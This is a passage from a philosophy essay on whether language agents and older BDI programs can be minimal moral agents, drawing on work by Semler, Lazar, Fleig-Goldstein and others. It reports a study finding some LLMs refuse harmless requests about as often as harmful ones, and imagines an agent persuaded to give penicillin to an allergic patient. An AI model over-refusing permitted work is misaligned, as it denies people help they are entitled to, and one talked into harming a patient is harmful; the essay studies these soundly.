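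Butlin held a demanding view of desire well before there were language agents, so he probably did not design these conditions to keep machines out. In a 2017 paper, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, he distinguished desires from basic drives and concluded that even hunger is not a desire. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to reject his general approach, and it is fair to ask whether the conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of it in humans.

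### Persistent goals and shifting ones

Some people who write about AI use "want" in a much less demanding sense. In the forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an AI wants something if it keeps steering back towards a target whatever obstacles it meets. The post's example is a blender. We wouldn't say it wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. The post explicitly makes no claim about internal states.

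In this sense the original robot wants very little, since a shut door stops it. An agent that has learned to finish long tasks, and tries another approach when one fails, wants much more. The difference is real, but it gives the argument about moral agency only limited support, because Quinn's man with the ladder also has wants of this kind. A commenter on *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* points out that a system can achieve long-run goals even if the core components doing the work don't want to achieve them, as seems common in corporations, and sees similar dynamics in language model agents.

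Language agents may also be worse than BDI programs at keeping a goal. Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent needs to stay recognizably the same over time, with goals and actions that don't contradict each other, and that four features of LLMs work against this. An LLM has no memory between calls, and it can answer the same question differently each time. Small changes in wording can add up to large differences in its output, including its stated goals and plans. It receives everything as text, so an ambiguous description can change how it interprets its situation. They also warn that as the software adds more text to the prompt, the LLM may give less weight to the part that defines the agent.

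Perrier and Bennett note that older programs had fewer of these troubles because they worked with relatively fixed sets of concepts of limited scope. A nurse can't make the robot's goal drift by phrasing an order differently. But Perrier and Bennett wrote a position paper, in which they call for measurements of stability and rely on other people's studies for their claims about LLMs. Developers have since done much to make LLMs more consistent, so the paper is better evidence of a weakness to look for than of how often a current agent abandons its goal.

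Stability isn't enough to make something a desire, since the habit of Quinn's man is very stable and isn't one. But instability makes it harder to say that a sentence in a file is what the agent wants. If slightly rewording "Keep the vaccines usable" would lead the vaccine agent to a quite different plan, the sentence does not play the steady role that a desire plays in a person.

### Saying no to both

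Butlin's account thus offers a direct way to deny the result for both kinds of system. If desire requires goals that a system has acquired and adjusted in light of its other concerns, then neither the robot nor a Smallville character has desires, and premise 2 is false. The critic doesn't need to rely on the intuition that calling a BDI program a moral agent is absurd, or find a feature that Isabella has and the robot lacks. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on agency and ethical standing, may lead to a similar verdict from a different starting point. It draws on Deacon's view that genuine purposes begin in systems whose parts actively work to keep one another going, and neither a belief base nor a folder of text files does anything like that.

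The reply is weaker against agents that developers have trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. A single kind of reward has shaped how such an agent handles thousands of tasks, somewhat like the common reward signals that Butlin mentions. This training also makes the stored goal a poor candidate for the agent's desire, because the clinic's sentence about the vaccines comes with the job and the agent would pursue a different sentence just as readily. Training has instilled a general disposition to complete whatever task the agent receives. That disposition is more plausibly the agent's own than anything the robot has, because the robot's readiness to carry out orders is part of an interpreter that someone wrote.

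But it would be an odd thing to want. Someone who worked very skillfully to keep vaccines cold, but would have worked just as hard to warm them if those had been the instructions in the note, would be hard to tell apart from the man with the radios.

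## What moral agency asks for beyond beliefs and desires

Suppose a language agent has beliefs and desires, however odd the desires, and is therefore an agent. By premise 4, it is also a minimal moral agent if it acts on morally weighty matters. But a two-year-old can act on a weighty matter too. A child visiting Ana in hospital might want the shiny clip on Ana's drip, believe that pulling will get it, and pull. Ana could die as a result, but nobody would think that the child, or a cat that did the same, had wronged her.

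Semler's explanation is that toddlers are agents because they can act, but not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands, whatever one thinks of BDI programs. This helps defenders of language agents. A condition added only to exclude the medicine-delivery robot would look contrived, but any reasonable account needs one that excludes toddlers and cats.

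### Four capacities

Semler holds that a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and have moral understanding. Semler describes each capacity mostly by what a system that has it can do, so we can check both belief-desire-intention programs and language agents for it.

Semler takes the usual view of action, and premise 3 relies on it. Looser notions of agency, on which even bacteria act, are not enough. Whether the robot acts therefore depends on which theory of belief one accepts. Semler (2025) concludes in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing LLMs lack mental states on both interpretationist and representationalist theories. Anyone who agrees can reject premise 2 without considering the other three capacities. Those capacities matter if language agents do act.

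Possessing a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. Moral agents need some idea of what morality covers, though not a correct moral theory, and they should at least be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The robot's program has symbols for rooms and allergies but none for harm or wrongness. A programmer could add the atom `wrong(deliver(penicillin, ben))`, but the interpreter would only match it like any other atom. A language agent can explain why hitting a patient is wrong in a way that arriving after visiting hours is not. Semler accepts that some AI systems already use moral concepts accurately, but thinks that really possessing them may take more.

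A moral agent responds to moral reasons, which means it notices the morally relevant features of a situation, takes them to count for or against an action, and decides differently when they change. In Semler's example, Aleks's quick way home would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice the danger, treat it as a reason to take the longer path, and then take that path.

The robot does something like noticing and deciding, because a recorded allergy changes what it does. But nothing in the program treats the allergy as counting *against* a delivery. When the condition `not allergic(Patient, Drug)` fails, the plan simply doesn't apply, just as it wouldn't if the room number were missing. Suppose Ben has an infection that only penicillin will cure, and his doctor decides to risk a reaction and stay at his bedside. A nurse would still see the allergy as a reason against giving him the drug, but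 one outweighed by other reasons. The robot would keep messaging the pharmacist. A language agent would probably take the doctor's note into account, mention the allergy, and deliver the drug.

Moral understanding is a grasp of why moral reasons are reasons. Semler borrows a list of the abilities it involves from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, conclude from the reason that the act is wrong, and do the same in similar cases. A person following a moral rulebook might give every reason its proper weight without being able to do any of this. The robot with 10,000 plans resembles that person, and it would deliver amoxicillin to Ben unless someone had written a rule against it. A language agent can do everything on Hills's list, at least in writing.

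### Programs with ranked principles

An objector could respond by building a BDI program that has explicit principles and uses them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They created Ethan, a BDI language in which each program lists ethical concerns, such as not colliding with people, and ranks each one with a whole number. A larger number means that violating the concern is worse.

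The aircraft's ordinary plans already follow the rules of the air, so the ranks matter only when no plan applies or when the program has tried its plans and they haven't worked. The program then asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner attaches to each new plan a list of the concerns it might violate, and the program compares the lists. If nₖ(p) is the number of concerns of rank k that plan p puts at risk, the rule amounts to this:

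p is more ethical than q if nₖ(p) < nₖ(q) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ

In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
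| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program rejects the field with people because only that option puts a concern of rank 5 at risk. The other two options tie at rank 4, and the program chooses the road because landing among the power lines also risks a violation of rank 3.

In another scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches an unmanned aircraft head-on and matches its changes of course. The program first turns right, as the rules of the air require. When that fails, it requests new plans, turns left in breach of the rules, and finally returns to base. Dennis and colleagues examined this scenario with a model checker, software that explores every course of events a model allows. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. The checks showed that the program chose a plan that put a concern at risk only when every other plan it had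 not yet tried would put an equally or more serious concern at risk.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim that such a program can be shown to choose the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. This claim is about how the program selects plans, not whether it is a moral agent. In the earlier paper they point out that the program chooses its actions autonomously but not its ethical concerns, which come from outside. Some researchers in this field state outright that responsibility stays with the people who commission, design and build the machine.

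The philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical machine, which Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate.

- **Ethical impact agents** affect people for good or ill, as a vaccine refrigerator does.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave acceptably because their designers built in safeguards.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent ethical considerations and reason with them.
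- **Full ethical agents** make ethical judgements of their own and can justify them, as most adults can.

In Moor's classification, the medicine-delivery robot is an implicit ethical agent, because its programmer's concern about allergies appears only as a condition in two plans. An Ethan program is an explicit ethical agent. Dennis and Fisher report that most experts think no existing system is a full moral agent. A minimal moral agent would presumably fall between explicit and full, a level Moor's classification doesn't include.

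By Semler's standards, an Ethan program does better than the robot. A risk to infrastructure counts against landing on the road, but the program may still choose the road if the alternatives are worse. This weighing is crude, since no number of lesser harms can outweigh a greater one. Still, it means a defender of language agents can't say that BDI programs never treat anything as a reason against an action.

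However, an Ethan program can't notice the reasons it weighs. It depends on the planner to identify which concerns each plan puts at risk, and Dennis and colleagues wrote the planner's answers for these scenarios by hand. It also can't tell moral norms from conventional ones. The rule that aircraft should turn right is a convention, since pilots could have agreed on left instead, whereas running people down would be wrong whatever anyone had agreed. In an Ethan program, the only difference between the two concerns is that one has a higher number.

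An apparent slip in the paper shows how little the program understands the numbers it uses. In a scenario where an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, the text ranks the possible harms from least to most serious, with damage to the aircraft at 1, airport hardware at 2, people at 3 and a manned aircraft ahead at 4. The program therefore turns left into the runway lights. But the printed code has the four numbers in reverse order. Under the rule in the text, a program with those numbers would go straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could prove that it had chosen the most ethical plan by its own ranking.

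### Response to reasons, or fluent talk about them

A language agent's advantage is thus that it seems able to identify what matters on its own. How well it can do this is an empirical question, and the evidence so far consists mostly of what LLMs write about short written cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse in such tests. Analytical competence is knowing which reasons support which actions, and practical competence is being disposed to act accordingly. A moral philosopher, for example, may have a lot of analytical competence and still behave badly.

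In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the moral competence of LLMs. They found that all but one of the papers had LLMs give verdicts on cases, and that 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid volunteers. Only 33 asked for justifications. They counted one paper that made LLMs extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. In nearly all the others, the people who wrote the cases had already done what the planner does for an Ethan program.

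Only three papers tested whether an LLM could tell that it needed more information before deciding. This ability matters in practice. For example, a nurse about to give a patient penicillin would notice that the patient's allergy record was blank and ask about allergies.

Lazar describes several newer studies from his research group that try to improve on earlier ones. In one, the researchers generated 1,000 cases, asked LLMs to list the morally relevant features of each, and then buried the same cases in irrelevant detail or in the middle of a chat. The LLMs mostly picked out the same features. Lazar thinks the problem of identifying morally relevant features may be close to solved for written cases, though he allows that the test may be too easy.

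Another study started from MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best LLMs met about 60 to 70% of the criteria. Lazar's group doubted that this showed poor reasoning, because nobody knew how well a person would score on the same task. When they asked LLMs to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done, the scores rose to as much as 89%. They also found that some of the philosophers' criteria were ambiguous, and that LLMs scored noticeably higher once these were clarified.

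These results make it hard to maintain that LLMs merely repeat moral phrases. An LLM that can list what matters in an unfamiliar case, and write criteria as clear as an expert's, has most of the abilities on Hills's list. But both studies measured analytical competence, and an LLM could do very well in them and still ignore its own analysis when it had a task to finish. Snoswell and colleagues believe that LLMs understand morality far better than they behave.

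A study that Lazar calls "Blind Refusal" comes closer to practice because it tests when LLMs refuse requests. It uses realistic cases in which people want help getting round a rule that is absurd, unjust or illegitimate, and where helping would harm nobody. It also includes control cases in which an LLM would be right to refuse. A system that responds to reasons should refuse much more often in the control cases. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok was about as undiscriminating, but it helped with the harmless requests and many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better, though they too refused some requests that they should have granted.

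This study tests Semler's third part of responsiveness, deciding differently when the reasons change. Its results suggest that some LLMs have this ability to a modest degree and others hardly have it at all. Lazar attributes the shortfall to the way developers train LLMs to be cautious, not to any limit on what the models can understand. That may be right, but a person raised to obey every rule, including the absurd ones, would also be responding to the rules rather than to the reasons for them.

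His group's study of coherence had more mixed results. The researchers built 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements that get steadily better or worse in one respect. One ladder might run from saving one person's life to saving a hundred. They had LLMs choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If an LLM prefers saving a hundred people to saving ten, it should choose saving a hundred over, say, protecting a forest at least as often as it chooses saving ten over protecting the forest. The best LLMs scored between 70 and 80% for coherence, while GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later stages of training, scored 10%.

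An Ethan program would score 100% on any such test because its ranks put all its concerns in a fixed order, but it has only a handful of concerns and can't recognize them for itself. LLMs can recognize almost any concern but are not fully coherent about how much each one matters. If moral agency requires both recognizing concerns and weighing them coherently, neither system quite has it, though it is much easier to imagine an LLM becoming more coherent than an Ethan program learning to notice that someone is in danger.

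### Consciousness and commitment

Some philosophers would consider all these tests irrelevant, because they think moral agency requires consciousness, which neither kind of system could show by passing them. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz made a related case in 2021, calling algorithms "moral zombies" after the philosophers' term for imaginary beings that behave just as we do but feel nothing.

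On Véliz's view, a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons as well as register them. People can sympathize with kinds of pain they have never felt, but they need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. When we consider doing something, we imagine how it might feel to those it affects, and this moves us. A robot that has never felt anything could store the fact that penicillin would hurt Ben, but on this view the fact could not matter to it.

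Semler replies that this describes how people usually make moral decisions but not how any agent must. People sometimes reason their way to a decision with no feeling either way, or against their feelings, and we don't conclude that they were unresponsive to reasons. People can also often understand what they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and we can see that making an octopus suffer is wrong even if we have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler then imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. It isn't obvious what else the zombie would need before we could hold it responsible.

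The people in the first two examples have feelings of their own, so Véliz can say that they extend what they know of pain to strangers and octopuses. Semler acknowledges this, and also that the possibility of moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, because no existing entity has it. The zombie has no feelings, but a reader who already agrees with Véliz will deny that it understands. Semler's more modest conclusion seems fair. Those who insist on consciousness still need to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and what a slight acquaintance with pain would add.

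If Himma and Véliz are right, a BDI program is not a moral agent, and neither is a language agent unless it is conscious. The comparison between the two would then matter little.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that language agents are not moral agents, without mentioning consciousness as a condition. It argues that responsibility requires commitments, which are possible only for something that can take its actions as its own and whose states have meaning *for it*. A person who deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action and can be asked to justify it, whereas someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure has not. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because the number on its display has only derived meaning. The paper puts LLMs in the same category as the thermometer. An LLM may write in one conversation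 that people ought to keep their promises and in another that breaking them is fine, and it treats neither statement as binding.

BDI programs also fail this standard, although they keep data structures that programmers call commitments. A single-minded BDI agent never contradicts itself about what it is doing, but this consistency is not enough, because it comes from a rule in the interpreter and the meaning of the agent's symbols comes from the programmers.

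The argument is weaker about LLMs than it first appears. Its main evidence that they lack commitments is that they learn to predict the next word and then produce text by sampling from the probabilities. As Cappelen and Dever's hundred-dollar bill example showed, a true description of that kind doesn't rule out further properties. It also leaves out an important part of how current LLMs learn. According to the paper, developers use sampling only after training, but in reinforcement learning an LLM samples many attempts at a task during training, and training reinforces those that succeed. People also contradict themselves about promises, and we judge whether a particular person is committed to keeping hers by how she behaves when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

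### Keeping to a norm under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) turns this thought into a test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. Like *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the paper makes responsibility depend on commitments, but it looks for them in behaviour. Being committed to a norm is more than tending to follow it. A committed person may often fail to follow the norm, as long as she accepts criticism for failing and tries to do better.

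To apply the test, an experimenter chooses a norm, sees how a system keeps to it, and then changes one of the system's limits. She might make a person hungry, shorten the time available, or give an LLM misleading information. The question is whether the system adapts and does as well as anything with those new limits could. Let S(C) be the strategies open to a system with limits C, and let V(s) measure how well strategy s serves the norm. If the experimenter changes the limits to C′, the system passes if it adopts a strategy s′ for which

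V(s′) = max { V(s) : s ∈ S(C′) }

Few systems pass the test for every change, and the conditions under which a system fails show how strong its commitment is. If one vegan eats meat only when she is starving, and another eats it when he is starving or to be polite, she is more committed, because the conditions under which she gives in are a proper subset of his. If neither set contains the other, the test doesn't rank the two.

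Fleig-Goldstein thinks that some LLMs have real but limited commitments. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologize and agree, whereas GPT-4 stood by 6. But many image generators fail badly. When asked for a room with no elephant, they draw a room with an elephant, apologize when someone points it out, and draw another elephant.

One norm is that nobody should get a drug they are allergic to. The robot breaks it whenever a record is missing or a drug has an unfamiliar name. A language agent would handle the unfamiliar name and might ask about the missing record, but a visitor who confidently told it that Ben had outgrown his allergy might persuade it to hand over the penicillin. The robot can't be persuaded of anything. Each system fails under conditions where the other doesn't, so the test doesn't show that the language agent is more committed to the norm than a thirteen-line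 program.

Older belief-desire-intention programs and language agents differ in what happens after a failure. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures into excusable, forgivable and competence-undermining ones, mainly by whether the system could reasonably have overcome the limit that caused them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is passing him dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who keeps driving drunk should lose his licence. A system that can't improve when someone explains its mistake has a competence-undermining limit.

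The robot has that kind of limit, since explanations have no effect on it and only a programmer can change its plans. A language agent with a memory file can at least record that visitors' claims about allergies need checking, and it may act on this the next time. A hospital could find out whether it does so reliably, or behaves like the image generators, by testing it with a few hundred simulated visitors. The answer may well differ between LLMs.

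The test has its own weakness, because an addict who finds a new supplier every time the old one disappears would pass it for the goal of taking heroin, even if he badly wishes he could stop. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any end, but the addict isn't committed to heroin in the sense that matters for responsibility, since he doesn't think he ought to take it. The test would also count Quinn's man with the ladder as deeply committed to radios. Passing it shows that a system is persistent and ingenious in serving a norm, but perhaps not that the system thinks it should keep the norm.

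Older programs can also meet low standards for moral agency. If its brakes fail or its first manoeuvre doesn't work, an Ethan program switches to the best plan it has left, which is a narrow version of what the test requires. Fleig-Goldstein similarly holds that a dog that resists food on the table has a commitment of sorts, but usually one too weak to make the dog responsible.

The test makes no use of stored beliefs or goals, which is the bigger problem for the argument about stored text. The experimenter chooses the norm and watches what the system does. Fleig-Goldstein leaves open whether responsibility also requires beliefs and desires, and doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify them by examining an AI system's internals. Anyone can read a BDI program's stored beliefs in a text editor, but this makes no difference to the test result. If a language agent kept Ben safe from every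 persuasive visitor and learned from the one who fooled it, that would be some evidence of moral agency, and the evidence would be equally strong whether or not anyone had read its memory files.

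## Systems that combine the two designs

If people can judge whether a language agent keeps to a norm without reading its memory files, the files may matter less than the argument assumes. Comparing a whole language agent with the medicine-delivery robot can't show which part of the agent is important, because the two differ in so many ways. But researchers have built systems that fall between them, and we can order these by how much of the robot's work an LLM does. Most are small prototypes. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds LLM calls to an older agent programming language, cites a survey that found little work on putting LLMs into toolkits of this kind.

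### An LLM that only translates

At a minimum, an LLM can let people talk to a BDI program. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes software that does this for programs written in Jason. The software first sends each program a few extra plans that make it list the atoms in its beliefs, triggers and contexts. It then processes each sentence a user types in three steps.

1. It finds the listed atom closest in meaning to the sentence, much as Smallville's software judged relevance. If none is close enough, it tells the person that it hasn't understood.
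2. An LLM classifies the sentence as telling the program something, asking it something or requesting an action.
3. The LLM rewrites the chosen atom to fit the details of the sentence.

The BDI program receives the result as an ordinary message, and the LLM turns the program's replies into sentences. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando tested the three steps on sentences from ten domains, such as banking and cooking, using small LLMs that run on a laptop. On average, the software found the right atom for 82.9% of the sentences and the right message type for 63.6%, but got the exact content right for only 25.2%. Some of the content errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, and larger LLMs would probably do better.

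If a nurse tells the robot, "Ana came out in hives last time she had penicillin," an LLM could well turn this into `allergic(ana, penicillin)`, and the robot would then withhold the drug. The connection between hives and allergies, which nobody wrote into the program, would affect what happens to Ana. But the program would withhold the drug by the same plan as before, and the atom would have the same effect if a clerk had typed it. If the nurse says instead that Ben can't breathe, ChatBDI will either report that it hasn't understood or translate the sentence into the closest atom it has.

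Gatti and colleagues think that LLMs lack goals and intentions, so they call the BDI program the "intentional brain" of the combined system and the LLM its "language actuator". (Bădică and colleagues describe ChatBDI as using the LLM to select intentions, but its designers write that the BDI program does this.) If the work is divided this way, adding the LLM doesn't make the robot a better candidate for moral agency, because the LLM only handles language.

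A combined system might seem a better candidate for moral agency, however. Gatti's *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* describes programs that talk through ChatBDI, have bodies in a three-dimensional world, and act according to a simulated mood and personality. People would probably find it easier to blame a robot like that, even if its decisions about Ana still came from the same two plans.

### Beliefs and plans in English

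Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, replace the atoms themselves with sentences. Their system, NatBDI, keeps the BDI cycle, but its beliefs are the sentences of the latest description of its surroundings. Its plans are also in English, in a fixed form. A plan for the robot might look like this:

```
IF your task is to give Ben amoxicillin
CONSIDERING Ben is allergic to amoxicillin
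THEN:
message the pharmacist
```

Matching symbols no longer works, because the same fact can appear in different words. NatBDI therefore uses a classifier, a neural network that judges whether one sentence follows from another but does not write text. If B is the set of beliefs and C the set of conditions in a plan, the plan is applicable when

for every c ∈ C there is some b ∈ B such that b entails c

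For example, a belief that the room is called the kitchen entails the condition "you are in the kitchen".

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. When no plan applied, a fallback network that had learned by trial and error chose the next action. On a scale from 0 to 1, this network alone scored 0.66 at finding a non-living object and 0.03 at melting a substance. NatBDI scored 0.98 at finding the object with 30 plans and 0.67 at melting with 13 plans. People had written most of the knowledge in these plans, and the system still struggled with situations that no plan covered, such as a broken stove. With the same 13 plans but a classifier about a sixteenth of the size, the melting score fell to 0.23.

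This design could correct one of the robot's worst mistakes. The original program would deliver amoxicillin to Ben because it has no atom for that drug. A classifier that had learned enough about medicines would label "Ben is allergic to penicillin" as entailing the condition in the plan above, and the robot would withhold the drug. Replacing the words with codes would now disrupt the robot, as it disrupts a language agent.

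Few people would say that this sensitivity to words is enough for moral agency, though, since a search engine that returns pages about amoxicillin when someone types "penicillin" has much the same sensitivity. NatBDI also checks each condition against one belief at a time. It couldn't combine Ben's allergy, his capsule and his fall unless someone had written a plan with a condition for each.

### An LLM that writes missing plans

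Burattini, Baiardi and colleagues point out in *The Gap Between BDI Agents and Semantic Hypermedia* that BDI programs generally adapt poorly to situations their developers didn't anticipate. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use an LLM to write the missing plans. When a goal has no applicable plan, their software sends the LLM the goal, the program's beliefs, the actions the program can perform, and the programmers' English descriptions of what each of these means. The LLM returns one or more plans, which the software adds to the plan library. The new plans may contain goals and beliefs that the programmers never thought of, but not new actions.

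Their example is a robot that moves on a grid, sees only the neighbouring squares, and starts with the goal of reaching home but no plans. If home isn't in sight, a good plan would be to move in a random free direction and try again. This plan contains a new subgoal, choosing a free direction, so the software would go back to the LLM for a plan to achieve it.

Ciatto and colleagues ran this task five times with each of four LLMs from 2025. The robot got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs are too few to rank the models, and all four are now out of date. On average, GPT-4.1's plans used one goal per run in a way that didn't fit the programmers' description, so a plan can work even when the LLM has misread what a goal is for. Battistini reports in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, a master's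 thesis on the same project, that few attempts succeeded when the prompt contained no hints or remarks.

Ciatto and colleagues say that any event without an applicable plan could set off this process, although their experiment involved only goals. If Ben's fall did so, the LLM would receive the allergy, the capsule and the fall together, and might write:

```
+on_floor(Patient)
   :  given(Patient, Drug)
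   <- tell_pharmacist(Drug, Patient).
```

The robot has no action for calling a doctor, and the LLM can't add one, so telling the pharmacist which drug Ben took may be the best it can do. Even so, the robot would have responded to an event no programmer had planned for, using whichever beliefs were relevant. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) proposes using an LLM similarly in Lilobot, the program that plays a child, to handle trainees' messages that don't fit any type on its list.

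However, the LLM would not help when a doctor decides that Ben must have penicillin despite his allergy. The plan `@withhold` still applies, so the software never consults the LLM. For the same reason, the robot would keep delivering amoxicillin to Ben. This design helps when the programmers wrote no plan for a situation, but not when they wrote a wrong one.

The new plan also stays in the plan library. If someone disconnects the LLM the next day, the robot will still message the pharmacist when another patient falls, and its program will be identical to one whose programmer typed the same three lines. If the robot was a minimal moral agent while the LLM was connected, disconnecting the LLM should make no difference, since the robot would treat the next patient just as it treated Ben. So, as with the copied route scores, either the robot with the typed plan is also a minimal moral agent or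 a robot's status depends on who wrote its plan.

### An LLM that makes every choice

*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to describe conversational agents in BDI terms, including agents in which an LLM makes all the decisions, rather than a new system. It supplements beliefs, desires and intentions with a purpose, which is the reason the agent exists, and guidelines, which limit how it may act.

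Walker and colleagues give the example of a healthcare assistant that takes a call from a patient who wants his test results. Its beliefs include that the results show a serious condition and that the patient has reacted emotionally before. Its desires include informing him and preventing unnecessary distress, and it has a guideline that a human should be nearby or involved when he hears sensitive news. The assistant tells him the results are ready and books him an appointment with the doctor. In an LLM-driven system, all of this can be text in a prompt. Walker and colleagues think such a system doesn't need a fixed plan library and would be better without one.

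They report no experiments, and they warn against confusing beliefs, desires and intentions in this sense with the psychological ones. They also apply the same terms to a 2006 system that tracks the probabilities of what its user wants, and to a 2018 assistant that moves between hand-written states. This breadth is convenient for people who design conversational agents, but it means that describing a language agent in BDI terms does not distinguish it from much simpler software.

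The table gives the robot's most likely behaviour under each design in three cases. These are predictions from how the designs work, not measurements.

| What the neural network does | Someone orders amoxicillin for Ben | Ben falls | A doctor decides to risk penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original program) | Delivers it | Carries on | Withholds it |
| Translates speech | Delivers it | Carries on | Withholds it |
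| Matches English beliefs to plans | Withholds it | Carries on | Withholds it |
| Writes missing plans | Delivers it | Messages the pharmacist | Withholds it |
| Makes every choice | Withholds it | Sends for help | Delivers it |

No row is an obvious place for moral agency to begin. The improvements appear in different rows, and Ciatto and colleagues' design loses one of them by going back to atoms. Each design also comes in degrees. A robot with 10,000 plans might need an LLM to write a new one once a year, while a robot with two plans might need it to do so every few minutes.

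Something important can still change over a gradual series, just as children become moral agents without doing so on a particular birthday. But the series is awkward for premise 1, which was supposed to identify what makes language agents special, because the system in every row has stored beliefs and goals that guide its behaviour.

### Which part carries the argument

A defender of the argument faces a dilemma about whether the LLM or the stored text makes a language agent a candidate for moral agency.

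Suppose it is the LLM. The table supports this, since apart from the switch to English sentences and back, only the neural network's role changes from row to row. Much of the evidence about moral competence also supports it, since judging written cases requires no memory files. If someone emptied the files of a language agent that controlled the robot, the LLM would very likely still send for help when the camera showed a patient on the floor, though it wouldn't suspect an allergic reaction.

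But then the sentences in the files, which premises 1 and 2 are about, matter little to whether the system qualifies, and an LLM with no files might qualify by itself. Porter would welcome this, since his argument was about LLMs from the start. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not easily do so, because they doubt that an LLM alone has desires stable enough to be an agent at all. Andreas's experiment with imaginary authors gives a reason for the same doubt.

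A defender could instead hold that the stored beliefs and goals are what matter. This is close to Gatti and colleagues' view, on which the BDI program supplies the intentions and the LLM supplies fluent language. It also fits the argument as first stated, because premise 1 is only about stored states and what they cause. But the medicine-delivery robot has such states, and so did the programs of the 1990s, so the defender would have to accept them as minimal moral agents too.

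### Files and network together

The best reply is that neither part is enough alone. The robot's belief base records that Ben has an allergy, but the program has no representation of what an allergy is. An LLM contains a lot of information about allergies but none about Ben. Only a system with both can suspect that he is having a reaction. Walker and colleagues give much the same account of agents that look things up, saying that an LLM's parameters and the text it retrieves "jointly constitute" the agent's beliefs.

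Bădică and colleagues explain what the files add by using a distinction from older knowledge-based systems, which offered two services. Tell stored a fact permanently, and Ask drew conclusions from the stored facts. An LLM offers only Ask, as the example of Google's chief executive showed, but a memory file restores something like Tell. So the file lets the agent keep facts, and the LLM gives the stored sentences their content.

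Having both parts can't be enough, though, since the robot that talks through ChatBDI has both. The LLM also has to use the stored states when the system chooses what to do. A defender could therefore replace premise 1 with this:

If a system has lasting states that track how the world is and lasting states that set goals, and it chooses what to do based on what those states mean, then those states are beliefs and desires.

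This condition excludes the original robot and the one with a translator. NatBDI is a borderline case, because its classifier responds to what the beliefs mean but can only select plans that already exist. The condition matches Dennett's reason for crediting his improved thermostat with beliefs about heat, so it isn't contrived to keep BDI programs out. But it raises the disputed question of whether the words mean anything to the LLM, which the original premise avoided.

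A doctor with severe amnesia might write everything about her patients in a notebook. As the reply suggests, the notebook and her medical knowledge together explain why she withholds penicillin from Ben. If she lost the notebook, she would find it harder to act well over days and weeks, but she would still be a moral agent, because she could wrong the patient in front of her and we could hold her answerable for it.

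Besides the notebook, she has a settled concern for her patients. If training has given an LLM a comparable concern, then the LLM is the candidate for moral agency and its files are only a notebook. If it hasn't, the agent's ends come from its files, and it would follow a note to warm the vaccines as readily as a note to cool them. So the joint reply works well for beliefs but much less well for desires, because it is hard to find ends that belong to the combination rather than to one part.

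The reply is stronger when it comes to correction. After a visitor has talked a language agent into giving Ben penicillin, a nurse can explain the mistake and the agent can record the lesson, whereas explanations have no effect on the original robot. An LLM without files could also follow the nurse's explanation, but it would lose the lesson when the conversation ended, so learning from her requires both the LLM and the files. None of the four projects tested anything like this. A hospital could test it by giving the same explanation to an LLM with files and an LLM without them, then sending each another visitor the next day.

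A BDI program might do part of this too. Gatti and colleagues plan to extend ChatBDI so that people can teach a program new plans in ordinary language. A nurse could say, "Check with the pharmacist before you believe a visitor about an allergy", and the robot would store this as a plan and follow it afterwards. But she would have to work out the rule herself. If she said only that the visitor was mistaken and that Ben could have died, the robot would have no plan to store, whereas a language agent might work out that it should have checked.
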